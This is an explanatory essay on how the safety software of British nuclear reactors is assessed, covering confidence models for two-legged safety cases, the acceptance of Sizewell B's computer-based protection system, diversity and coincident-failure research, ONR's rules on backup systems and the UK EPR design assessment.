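Each leg alone reduces the assessor's doubt, but adding the verification to the tests increases it nearly ninetyfold. This happens because the assessor initially thought the program had less than a 1% chance of being free of faults. Such a program will almost certainly fail verification if the specification is right, but in the model it always passes if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the assessor's estimate of the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The assessor also believes that the oracle is probably wrong if the specification is, so the 10,006 successful tests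 lose most of their value.

Testing by itself can also reduce confidence. In another case, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced it from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the assessor began to suspect that the oracle was missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases with a computer search and acknowledged that some of the beliefs in them might be unrealistic. The results also depend partly on the model's cautious assumptions. They show that such cases are possible, but Littlewood and Wright did not say how often they would occur with real experts and real systems. They found no case in which successful tests reduced the confidence already gained from a helpful verification, and suspected that their model does not allow one. But the tests can add almost no confidence. In one example, 19,921 successful tests raised it from 67.018% to 67.025%.

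Even if such cases are rare, an assessor who expects mistakes in a complex program but finds none should check that the analysis could have found them. One way is to put a few deliberate mistakes into a copy of the program and see whether the tools report them.

### Must both parts be sound?

The simpler model does not fully support ONR's rule that both parts of the case must be sound, because in that model even a poor second leg adds confidence. If the specification in Bloomfield and Littlewood's example had only a 50% chance of being right, adding the proof would still raise confidence from 81% to 90.5%, provided the doubts were independent.

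The case for ONR's rule is that evidence about one leg can change what an assessor should believe about the other. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that direct examination of a system can cast doubt on claims about how well its makers worked. In their example of testing and proof, one relevant test failure disproves the claim that the program has no faults, however careful the proof looked. A licensee therefore cannot score the two legs separately and let a high score make up for a low one.

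Researchers are still working on how to calculate such confidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a method based on how an argument divides its claims into smaller ones. ONR's guide does not call for such a calculation from licensees, and inspectors use their judgement to decide how strong the combined case is.

The models are still useful for deciding where to direct effort. Once each leg is reasonably strong, another thousand tests or a second analysis with a similar tool will usually add less than finding an assumption that both legs share. The most obvious one is that the specification is correct, since the maker builds from it and the assessors check against it. A review by plant engineers who did not write the specification could therefore add more than further analysis of the code.

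## How was the software protecting Sizewell B accepted?

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with software in its main protection system, which the American company Westinghouse supplied. Nuclear Electric, which was building the station, had to make the case for the system, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, had to judge that case. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) later gave Sizewell B as an example of how critically inspectors should examine a computer-based safety system. It was the report of a study group that advised the safety authorities.

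### Two protection systems

Sizewell B's primary protection system uses computers, and its secondary system does not. Either can shut the reactor down and start emergency equipment. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) reports that each system has four channels and acts when two of the four agree.

The primary system protects against every design basis fault, meaning any fault the designers had to plan for. Under the safety principles of the time, these were faults likely to occur more than once in 100,000 years. A minister told Parliament that the secondary system covers only the "less unlikely" of these faults (Hansard, 1989). For the rarer ones, the reactor's automatic protection therefore depends on the primary system's computers alone.

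The primary system reads sensors for neutron flux, coolant flow, pressure and steam generator water level, among other things. It also calculates quantities that no sensor measures directly. One such calculation, described in Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, estimates how close the fuel is to a condition where steam on its surface stops the water from cooling it properly. Computers were attractive partly because they could do calculations like this continuously, and partly because they take up less space than conventional equipment, which fills a great many cabinets to perform the same functions.

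The basic logic of a pressurised water reactor's protection system is not especially large. Welbourne estimates in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that about 80 conventional diagrams can represent it. Yet the program at Sizewell B had about 100,000 lines, plus roughly the same amount of configuration data, partly because the designers wanted a highly configurable system they could reuse in future plants. Littlewood and colleagues say this made the program more complex and harder to understand and analyse.

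The designers specified the system in a structured set of English documents, with logic diagrams to make the functions unambiguous. Programmers then wrote most of the code in PL/M-86, an Intel programming language, although Wilson names C and assembly language instead. The programmers followed coding standards that banned practices known to cause mistakes. The finished program went into read-only memory chips, so operators could change calibrations but could not add code.

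### How reliable did each system have to be?

Many regulators wanted radioactive releases from all causes to occur less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so Welbourne puts the required probability of failure on demand (pfd) at 1 in 10 million.

*A History and Proposed Development of the Sizewell B Level 2 PSA* (Hudson, 2024) reports that the designers of Sizewell B set a target of less than one uncontrolled release in a million years. They defined an uncontrolled release as an accident that would give a dose of more than 100 mSv at the site fence.

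The designers divided the required pfd between the two systems. ONR gives the figures in TAG 046 as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which give a combined pfd of 1 in 10 million if the systems fail independently. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives 1 in 1,000 as the requirement for the primary system. That leaves 1 in 10,000, the stricter requirement, for the simpler secondary system.

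The lower reliability requirement made the software easier to justify, because supporting it takes only a tenth as many tests. It also left a margin between the reliability required of the software and the best figure that the inspectorate would accept for any computer system.

For faults that only the primary system covers, however, there is no second figure to multiply by. The frequencies in this table are illustrative:

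| How often the fault occurs | Systems that respond | Combined pfd | How often the protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | Both | 1 in 10 million | Once in a million years |
| Once in 100 years | Primary only | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years |
| Once in 10,000 years | Primary only | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 10 million years |

The fault in the middle row would exceed the target tenfold by itself. To stay within one release in a million years, the secondary system would have to cover any fault that occurs more than about once in 1,000 years, unless something else prevented the release. The plant's safety therefore depended on which faults the designers chose the secondary system to cover, and on whether they had estimated the fault frequencies correctly.

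The inspectorate did not think anyone could calculate the software's pfd in advance, but it could still use the plant's risk analysis to find out how reliable the software needed to be. Analysts would vary the assumed pfd and see when the plant's risk became too high. In the first row of the table, for example, worsening the primary system's pfd from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would raise the accident frequency to once in 100,000 years. This method provides no evidence that the software is reliable enough.

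### What did the inspectorate ask for?

By November 1990, Nuclear Electric was testing a prototype of the computer system, but none of the prototype's hardware would go into the reactor. Nuclear Electric planned to load fuel in December 1993. According to Hansard (1990), a minister told Parliament that the inspectorate would not allow this until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system.

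In 1991 the inspectorate published its requirements for the software, which was an unusually open step. According to Hansard, it wanted a "robust demonstration of excellence of production", an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype to the finished system. The first two requirements closely resemble the two parts of today's argument.

Two inspectors, Hunns and Wainwright, set out the approach in 1991 and presented it at a conference the following year. Hunns and Wainwright (1992), in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*, call it the "special case procedure". The inspectorate used this procedure when the nature of a technology ruled out the usual ways of proving that an item was sound. The licensee then had to build a different argument, usually from several kinds of evidence. For software, inspectors typically looked for:

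- use of accepted international standards, such as IEC 880, the forerunner of IEC 60880
- a suitable quality assurance programme
- a correct specification that engineers could trace through to the detailed design, including any functions added along the way
- independent verification and validation, with every analysis and test traceable to the specification
- commissioning tests of the system as part of the whole plant
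- sound arrangements for changing the hardware and software
- an independent assessment of the finished product, using manual analysis, analysis tools and dynamic tests.

Littlewood and colleagues call this list "a heavy burden". It was heavy partly because the inspectorate believed that neither prediction nor testing could yet establish a numerical reliability for software. The case therefore had to depend mainly on qualitative evidence.

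Events abroad also influenced the inspectorate. According to Hansard (1992), it had met regulators from the United States, Canada and France over several years. Welbourne writes that the British regulators learnt in particular from Canada, where the regulator had demanded much more evidence when the protection software for the Darlington plant was already at an advanced stage.

Britain only partly avoided the same problem. The inspectorate published its requirements at least ten months after prototype testing began, and the configurable design made the required analysis harder. The study group later recommended that designers consider how they will demonstrate safety from the earliest stages.

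### How did the assessors examine the program?

Nuclear Electric organised most of the examination of Westinghouse's work. It used outside companies, including the engineering firm NNC, where Welbourne had worked. These assessors were independent of Westinghouse but worked for Nuclear Electric, the licensee, an arrangement ONR still allows.

They reviewed the documents and the code, and traced each requirement to the code that implemented it. They also carried out three more specialised checks.

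The first was static analysis with a British tool called MALPAS. Ward (1993) describes this work in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*. It was retrospective because the assessors analysed an existing program, not one written with the tool in mind. Tools like MALPAS could handle only a limited range of programming constructs, so engineers had to translate other code into a form the tool accepted. Littlewood and colleagues warn that translation takes a long time and can introduce errors into the analysis. The tools also assumed that a program does one thing at a time, and adapting them to even simple simultaneous processes was very difficult.

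The second check was for errors the compiler might have introduced. Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric worked on showing that the memory chips' contents were equivalent to the source code, and presented the work at a conference in Prague in April 1992.

The third check was dynamic testing, in which engineers fed simulated plant conditions into real protection equipment. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a programme planned for the second half of that year. Rolls-Royce and Associates developed the test harness, the equipment that supplies the signals and captures the responses. Each test followed a randomly chosen trajectory, a sequence of changing readings such as a real accident might produce. Testing with sequences can reveal mistakes that depend on the order or timing of events, which a single set of readings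 would miss.

The testers had the hardware for only one component, so they could not test the complete system statistically. Other functions, such as the voting between channels, needed other evidence. An assessor would also need an argument for how the tested component's probability of failure on demand translates into a figure for the whole system.

Even without these limits, the inspectorate would not have treated the results as a measurement of the pfd. In 1998 the study group reported the inspectorate's view that no dynamic demonstration of reliability was yet "sufficiently proven to be definitive".

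Welbourne cites 250 person-years for the whole demonstration. That is 400 lines of code per person-year, or fewer than two per working day. A large effort does not by itself show that the program was safe. The number and severity of the mistakes the assessors found would be better evidence.

### What did the critics say?

Members of Parliament questioned the use of computers while the system was still being designed. In 1989 Malcolm Bruce asked whether it was advisable to rely "solely" on them for reactor safety, and the minister pointed to the secondary system, which was not based on computers. Hansard (1990) records a question about delays to the secondary system's software, in reply to which the minister had to explain that the system was not computer-based.

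More specific criticism came from the government's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, which formally raised the subject in June 1992. According to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992), the committee's members worried that the software was complex enough to contain undetected design faults, and that the secondary system did not cover every possible fault. The committee wanted Nuclear Electric to act before loading fuel. The inspectorate had also asked the company to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure. Nuclear Electric denied that the backup was inadequate and said it would meet its legal duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable.

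In January 1993 the British Computer Society, Britain's main professional body for computing, sent the inspectorate an open letter with seven recommendations. Wilkie (1993) reported its main points in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*. The society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. It also identified gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification, so some errors might remain. It suggested upgrading the secondary system. Brian Wichmann, who chaired the group behind the letter, said Nuclear Electric had "undoubtedly" done a good job but questioned whether anyone could rely on so much code.

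Roy White, Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager at Sizewell, welcomed the letter as positive and replied that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. This was a fair answer to the complaint about remaining errors, because a pfd of 1 in 1,000 already allows for some. It was less convincing for the rarer faults, where the secondary system would not help if the software failed. The critics' request for a wider backup was more convincing than their objection to the number of lines of code.

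Their concern about complexity had some basis. Sizewell B was also going to use a French computer system called Controbloc P20, which Littlewood and colleagues list among the projects that companies abandoned, at great cost, because they had grown too complex.

The public also took an interest. By the end of January 1993, the trade minister Tim Eggar had received six letters from MPs on behalf of constituents, and his officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards (Hansard, 1993). The MP Martin O'Neill asked Eggar to require an independent investigation of the software.

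In March, Eggar reported the official replies to the computer society. The inspectorate thought it was already addressing every safety issue the letter raised. Nuclear Electric had found nothing that might undermine its case and planned no changes to the primary system, so it expected no delay or extra cost, as Hansard (1993) records. These answers may have been correct, but they gave outsiders no new evidence for judging the gaps the society had identified.

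Another scare followed when a computer virus called Yankee infected the construction team's office network on 29 June 1993. Newspapers reported it that autumn. Ford (1993) visited the site and concluded in *Sizewell B* that the virus had never threatened the protection system, which was separate from the office network and kept its program in read-only memory.

Nuclear Electric's press officer, Len Green, went further. He told Ford that the secondary system would intervene if the primary system malfunctioned so badly that it raised the reactor's power, and that every safety-critical feature had a backup. The first claim was reasonable for faults the secondary system covered, but the second is hard to reconcile with the official description of that system as covering only the more likely faults. Read-only memory also did not address the critics' main concern, because a mistake in the original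 program would be copied onto the chips.

### Permission to operate, and the record since

Nuclear Electric submitted its main safety report for operation in November 1992, when it was seeking consent to load fuel in 1994. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate had not finished assessing the case for the primary system in October 1993. It later accepted the case, and the station began generating in February 1995.

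The plant did not meet every numerical target in the original risk analysis, which used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Hudson reports that the estimated risk of death for an individual off the site was about 1.9 in 10 million per year, below the target of 1 in a million. But the estimated frequency of the largest releases was still slightly above its target of 1 in a million per year, even after Nuclear Electric added a procedure for spraying water into the containment building. The company therefore had to show that it had taken every reasonably practicable measure. Accepting the station, like accepting its software, partly meant judging whether enough had been done.

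In 1998 the study group reported that safety-critical computers in general appeared to have worked well in service, but that demonstrating their safety beforehand had often been difficult and expensive. It urged the organisations involved at Sizewell B to record their experience in as much detail as possible while people still remembered it. The group included Tooley, from Nuclear Electric, while Hunns attended as an observer and Wainwright served as technical secretary.

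Three decades of operation add only limited evidence to the reliability case. If the primary system had faced one real demand a year since 1995 and met every one, the record would support a pfd of only about 1 in 11 at 95% confidence. With ten demands a year, it would support about 1 in 100, still far short of the required 1 in 1,000.

The licensee, now EDF, also reviews the station's safety case every ten years, and submitted the third review in January 2024. In ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025), the inspector for control and instrumentation judged that part of the review adequate. The inspector looked at how EDF manages ageing and obsolete equipment, the conditions in which the equipment operates, the supply of spares, and staff knowledge. These matter because the protection system is built around Intel's 8086 processor, which dates from 1978, and EDF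 hopes to run the station until 2055. The published summary of the assessment does not cover the 1990s evidence for the software.

ONR judged other parts of the review inadequate, including the part on fault analysis. EDF had not shown that it had systematically compared the original analysis with modern standards. ONR wanted evidence that the analysis still gives clear requirements for the plant's systems, which would include the protection systems. An error in the fault analysis could also be in the software's specification, and the assessors in the 1990s checked the program against that specification.

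ONR found no immediate safety concern that would require a shutdown. But it required EDF to resubmit the inadequate parts, and said that until EDF had done so, it could not judge whether the station was suitable for operation to 2035.

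## Can two protection systems be counted on to fail independently?

Sizewell B's designers met a requirement of 1 failure in 10 million demands by multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the primary protection system by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one. That multiplication is correct only if the two systems fail independently. The general rule is:

pfd of the pair = pfd of the primary × chance that the backup fails when the primary has failed

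The backup must therefore fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the demands that the primary has failed on. These are likely to be unusual, such as a fast fault combined with a broken sensor. A backup that handles nearly all ordinary demands could fail much more often on them.

Suppose that 1 demand in 100,000 causes both systems to fail. These demands account for 1% of the primary's failures and 10% of the backup's, so each system still meets its own target. But the pair now fails about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times too often. Making the primary perfect on all other demands would reduce the pair's failure rate by less than 1%. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software points out that, without evidence about the overlap, the pfd of a pair could be anything from zero to the pfd of the more reliable system. Here the upper limit is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the product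 of the two systems' pfds.

Testing the two systems together would avoid the need to assume independence, but showing a pfd of 1 in 10 million at 99% confidence takes 46 million tests without a failure. At ten minutes a test, one rig would need about 876 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme reliabilities, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

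### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One way to avoid shared mistakes is to have separate teams each write their own version of the software. This technique, called N-version programming, dates from 1978, and its early supporters often assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

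Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each student worked alone from the same specification, and an earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and checked the answers against a trusted 28th version.

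The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in the million tests. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

Knight and Leveson also counted how often each Virginia program failed together with each Californian one. These are some of the pairs, with the number of shared failures that independence would predict:

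| Pair of versions | Failures of each in a million tests | Shared failures if independent | Actual shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8, because it failed every time version 8 did. Versions 6 and 22, which were less reliable, came close to failing independently. Most pairs did better than those at the top of the table, and more than three-quarters of the 162 pairs never failed together. On average, both programs in a pair failed in about 11 tests per million. That is over 60 times better than a single program, but 30 times worse than if the programs had failed independently. A second version usually helped a great deal, but a buyer could not have known from the way the programs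 were written whether a particular pair was prone to failing together.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Experience did not give much protection either, since the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a version that shared several faults with other people's.

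Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They said that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own later experiment had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults does not establish independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then analysed 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that the failures were not independent.

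A licensee that multiplies two pfds needs positive evidence of independence, and the critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment had none. They were right that 27 student programs of at most about 1,000 lines are very different from a reactor protection system, and Knight and Leveson said themselves that the result might not extend to other programs. Extra versions have since become much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying the technique again with large language models, but the lower cost does not necessarily make the versions more likely to fail independently.

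### Why separate teams fail on the same demands

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen even if the teams never met. In their model, some demands are harder to handle than others, and θ(x) is the proportion of programs that fail on demand x, out of all those that competent teams might write for a given job.

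If two teams work with no influence on each other, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular demand x is θ(x) × θ(x). In that narrow sense the programs are independent. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the pfd is an average over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average:

mean pfd of one program = E[θ]

mean pfd of a pair = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

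The last step uses the definition of variance, Var(θ), which measures how much the difficulty varies between demands. It is never negative, so the average pair's probability of failing together is never lower than the simple product. The two are equal only if every demand that can occur is equally hard.

The extra term can be very large. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that one program in ten fails on them, and that no program fails on anything else. The mean pfd of one program is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the mean pfds of two programs would give 1 in a million for the pair. The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. If one program has failed, the demand must be a hard one, so the other program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing instead of 1 in 1,000.

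This is a good reason to distrust the product of the two failure probabilities, but it doesn't give a better estimate. The model describes the average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written, and any particular pair may be better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that estimating θ(x) for a real system would take a large number of independently written programs, which no project will ever have.

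### Making the systems differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods. Method A then has one set of hard demands and method B another, and the formula becomes:

mean pfd of a pair = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if A's hard demands tend to be easy for B, in which case the two programs fail together less often than if they failed independently. Suppose again that each method has trouble with 1% of demands, and one program in ten fails on them. If the two sets of hard demands do not overlap, the programs never fail together. If a tenth of A's hard demands are also hard for B, the mean pfd of the pair is 1 in 100,000. This is ten times the product of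 the two methods' mean pfds, but a tenth of the figure for using the same method twice. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* suggests that a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, but notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case.

Engineers therefore try to build the two systems by different methods. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists different programming languages, compilers, operating systems, hardware and test teams as ways to do this. It gives most weight to functional diversity, where the two systems measure different things. For example, one system might trip the reactor on high temperature and the other on pressure. The Task Force requires functional diversity "whenever possible", because a mistake in handling pressure need not affect the temperature trip.

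Anything the two systems still share can cause them to fail together. Functionally diverse programs may run on the same operating system, and two otherwise different systems may use the same model of smart sensor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give an example from aviation in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008 because of a poor method of filtering spikes out of sensor data. The filtering software had no diverse backup.

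Keeping teams apart can also restrict communication that guards against mistakes in the requirements. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted such communication between software and system engineers. The Task Force admits that its advice on choosing between types of diversity rests mainly on engineering judgement, and that nobody can measure precisely how many shared failures a given choice prevents.

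### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby showed that the probabilities for two systems can legitimately be multiplied if one of them is the probability that a system contains a fault, rather than the probability that it fails on demand. Littlewood had been involved in the difficult assessment of Sizewell B's protection systems in the early 1990s. The primary system was too complex for anyone to claim that it had no faults, but the secondary system was so simple that such a claim might have been possible.

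Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be A's pfd, and pB the probability that B is not perfect. "Perfect" means that B will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. It may still depart from its detailed specification in harmless ways. Littlewood and Rushby prove that:

pfd of the pair ≤ pA × pB

The pair fails only if both systems fail, and B can fail only if it has a flaw, so the pair's pfd cannot exceed the chance that A fails and B is flawed. If A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, which makes a flawed B more likely to fail. But whether B has a flaw does not depend on the demand, so A's failure is no evidence about it. If pA and pB are known, they can therefore be multiplied to give an upper bound on the pair's pfd. This bound is pessimistic because it treats a flawed B as if it failed every time A does.

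The difficulty is now in justifying a value for pB. If A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, being 99% sure that B is perfect gives the pair a pfd of 1 in 100,000. Reaching 1 in 10 million would require 99.99% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest supporting the value of pB with a formal specification, a mathematical proof that the program matches it, and failure-free tests. However, an assessor would still need to believe that the chance of a dangerous mistake in the specification is below 1 in 10,000, and no industry has built enough comparable systems to check such a belief.

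Assessors also don't know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that both teams have misunderstood the same accident. In that case pA is 1 in 100 and pB is 1, meaning B is certainly flawed. Otherwise both are 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the average pA by the average pB gives about 1 in 83,000, but the correct average of the product is about 1 in 10,000, which is about eight times higher.

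*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) deals with this by using only what the assessor believes about each system separately, which makes the result even more pessimistic. In a simple case, an assessor who is 99% confident that pA is at most 1 in 1,000, and 99% confident that pB is at most 1 in 100, can be at least 98% confident that the product is at most 1 in 100,000, however the two doubts are connected.

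In another paper that year, which ONR's guide cites, Littlewood and Povyakalo considered two systems that may both have faults, and took into account how sure an inspector is that the pair fails together no more often than independent systems would. If the inspector is 90% sure of this for the Sizewell B figures, the worst case in the remaining 10% is that the pair is no more reliable than its better system, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. The average chance that both fail is then about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it due to the inspector's doubt. Even if the inspector is 99.9% sure, the average is 2 in 10 million, which is still twice the requirement.

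Researchers have since tried to make perfection easier to claim. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd so small that a failure is very unlikely in the system's lifetime. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* examines how experience with similar earlier systems could support a claim of perfection. Both papers help show what an assessor would have to believe, but neither makes 99.99% easy to justify.

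### What ONR accepts

In its guide to safety systems, ONR bases the need for diversity on the required probability of failure on demand. Identical channels can normally support claims down to 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 in exceptional cases. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, ONR expects diverse means of protection and a detailed analysis of common cause failures. Below 1 in a million, it expects more systems and more rigorous analysis, and advises designers to avoid relying on such low figures where possible.

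According to ONR, whether two complex computer systems can be shown to fail independently "remains an open question despite significant research". So in TAG 046, ONR also expects one of the two systems to be simple hardware with no computer where the plant needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000 and a failure could cause a large release. The guide gives the same advice for category A functions whenever a designer needs diverse systems and one of them is a computer.

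ONR leaves a way round this. A licensee may propose two different computer systems if it follows paragraph 191 of the SAPs, which explains principle ERL.1 and applies where reliability data do not exist. It calls for a case-by-case analysis that includes:

- a comprehensive examination of the scientific and technical issues
- a review of precedents in comparable circumstances
- an independent third-party assessment, where the item is complex enough to warrant one
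- periodic review of new technical information and good practice.

The third party checks the analysis of the two systems together, and this work does not count towards the independent checks on either system. Each system needs its own full case for production excellence and independent confidence building. The licensee must also commission an independent assessment of everything that could make both systems fail together, and must take account of relevant research. ONR calls this a "special case" procedure, the name its predecessor used for the software at Sizewell B. ONR also wants licensees to consider this procedure when they combine a computer-based protection system with a computer-based control system to achieve high reliability.

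The common position that ONR shares with other regulators is milder. It requires diversity "as needed", and says that where one of two diverse systems is computer-based, "consideration should be given" to a simple non-computer system for the other. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software only recommends the non-computer system. It considers that total independence usually cannot be demonstrated, and accepts a safety case that tolerates limited dependence between computer systems. A designer can therefore satisfy the common position with two computer systems and still have to add a non-computer system for Britain, as happened with the EPR.

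### Does the backup have to be free of computers?

A hardwired backup has no compiler, operating system or program to share with the primary system, and nobody can attack it with malicious code. It is usually small enough for engineers to examine completely. Much of its remaining unreliability comes from parts wearing out, such as relays that stick. This wear does not depend on the type of accident the reactor is undergoing, so it makes sense to multiply that part of the backup's pfd by the primary's.

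The argument is weaker for design mistakes. The engineers who forgot the 180-degree case could have left it out of a circuit as easily as out of a program. If there is a 1% chance that a hardwired backup has a design flaw, Littlewood and Rushby's formula guarantees only a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 for the pair, although the real probability may be much lower. ONR's rule therefore strengthens the case for multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10,000 but doesn't prove that the multiplication is valid.

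A hardwired backup also has practical drawbacks. Simple hardware cannot easily do the continuous calculations that some faults require, so the primary system may be the only protection against the rarer faults. Simple hardware also tends to be less able to test itself, so more failures stay hidden until the next inspection. Any second system can also shut the reactor down needlessly.

The most serious objection is that the theory favours simplicity and does not mention hardware. Littlewood and Rushby assume that both systems use software, which they thought likely in future even for nuclear plants. A few dozen lines of logic on a programmable chip, with a complete proof, might be a better candidate for perfection than a large cabinet of relays. But ONR treats such a chip as software, so the designer would have to use the case-by-case procedure.

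ONR's preference is still a reasonable starting point, because it is easier to check that a backup contains no computer than that it is simple enough to be perfect. Every supplier of a digital backup will say its product is simple, and under the case-by-case procedure the supplier has to prove it. A licensee that chooses this route risks ONR rejecting the design after it is largely complete.

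## How has the approach been applied to reactor designs since Sizewell B?

Generic Design Assessment is a voluntary process that lets a reactor designer find out whether ONR objects to its protection systems before anyone commits to building them. ONR examines the safety and security of the design, and the environmental regulators examine its effects on the environment. The process used to have four steps, and ONR examined the designer's claims in Step 2, the arguments in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4. It now has three: preparation, an assessment of the fundamentals and a detailed assessment. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which means that a company could build and operate the design safely in Great Britain. The confirmation is not a site licence or permission to build, and ONR issues it after examining only a sample of the safety case.

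Much of the software assessment is unfinished at that point because the final protection program usually does not exist yet. ONR divides the unfinished work into "GDA Issues" and "Assessment Findings". The designer must resolve GDA Issues before construction that affects nuclear safety can begin. Assessment Findings pass to the future licensee, often with a deadline such as the delivery of safety equipment to the site.

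### The UK EPR and a claim of one in a billion

The French companies EDF and AREVA submitted the UK EPR with the same control and instrumentation systems as Flamanville 3, an EPR then under construction in France. These systems used two computer platforms, each a family of hardware, basic software and engineering tools. TELEPERM XS ran the protection system. SPPA-T2000, a Siemens product developed for general commercial use, ran most of the plant's controls and provided backup protection.

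In April 2009, HSE, then the nuclear safety regulator, raised a formal "regulatory issue", warning that these arrangements could prevent the design from passing. Its inspectors called the architecture "overly complex" in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). The same company had originally developed both platforms, and the two were closely connected.

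The inspectors particularly objected to the direction of some connections. British practice allowed a protection system to send data to less important systems over a network, but not to receive data from them that way. In the EPR, lower-class systems could send the protection system "permissives", signals that allow or block some of its functions. A fault in an ordinary control computer might therefore have interfered with the system meant to protect the plant from such faults.

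The operators also had no class 1 displays or manual controls, and apparently had to use a class 3 system to trip the reactor by hand. The inspectors thought most of the systems they reviewed were classified too low.

The reliability claims were just as hard to accept. EDF and AREVA claimed a pfd of 1 in 100,000 for TELEPERM XS and 1 in 10,000 for SPPA-T2000, which together came to 1 in a billion. The first figure was ten times better than the usual limit for a computer system. The second was the best normally allowed for a class 1 system, although EDF and AREVA had placed SPPA-T2000 in classes 2 and 3. As far as HSE knew, SPPA-T2000 had not been developed to the nuclear standards for protection systems.

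HSE compared this with 1 in 10 million for Sizewell B's two systems combined on the most frequent faults. It put the claim for Sizewell B's computerised system alone at 1 in 10,000, while other accounts, including ONR's current guide, imply or state 1 in 1,000. Whichever figure is right, the EPR's designers claimed a hundred times greater reliability for two computer systems than Sizewell B's designers had claimed for a computer system and a hardwired one.

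Weaker claims alone would not have solved the problem. EDF and AREVA had tried more credible figures in their risk analysis, but there was little room to use them without bringing the plant's estimated risk close to or above the basic safety levels. HSE suggested a hardware backup like the one planned for Olkiluoto 3, an EPR under construction in Finland. The Finnish precedent was a strong argument under the ALARP test, because the companies could hardly call a backup impracticable when another plant of the same type was getting one.

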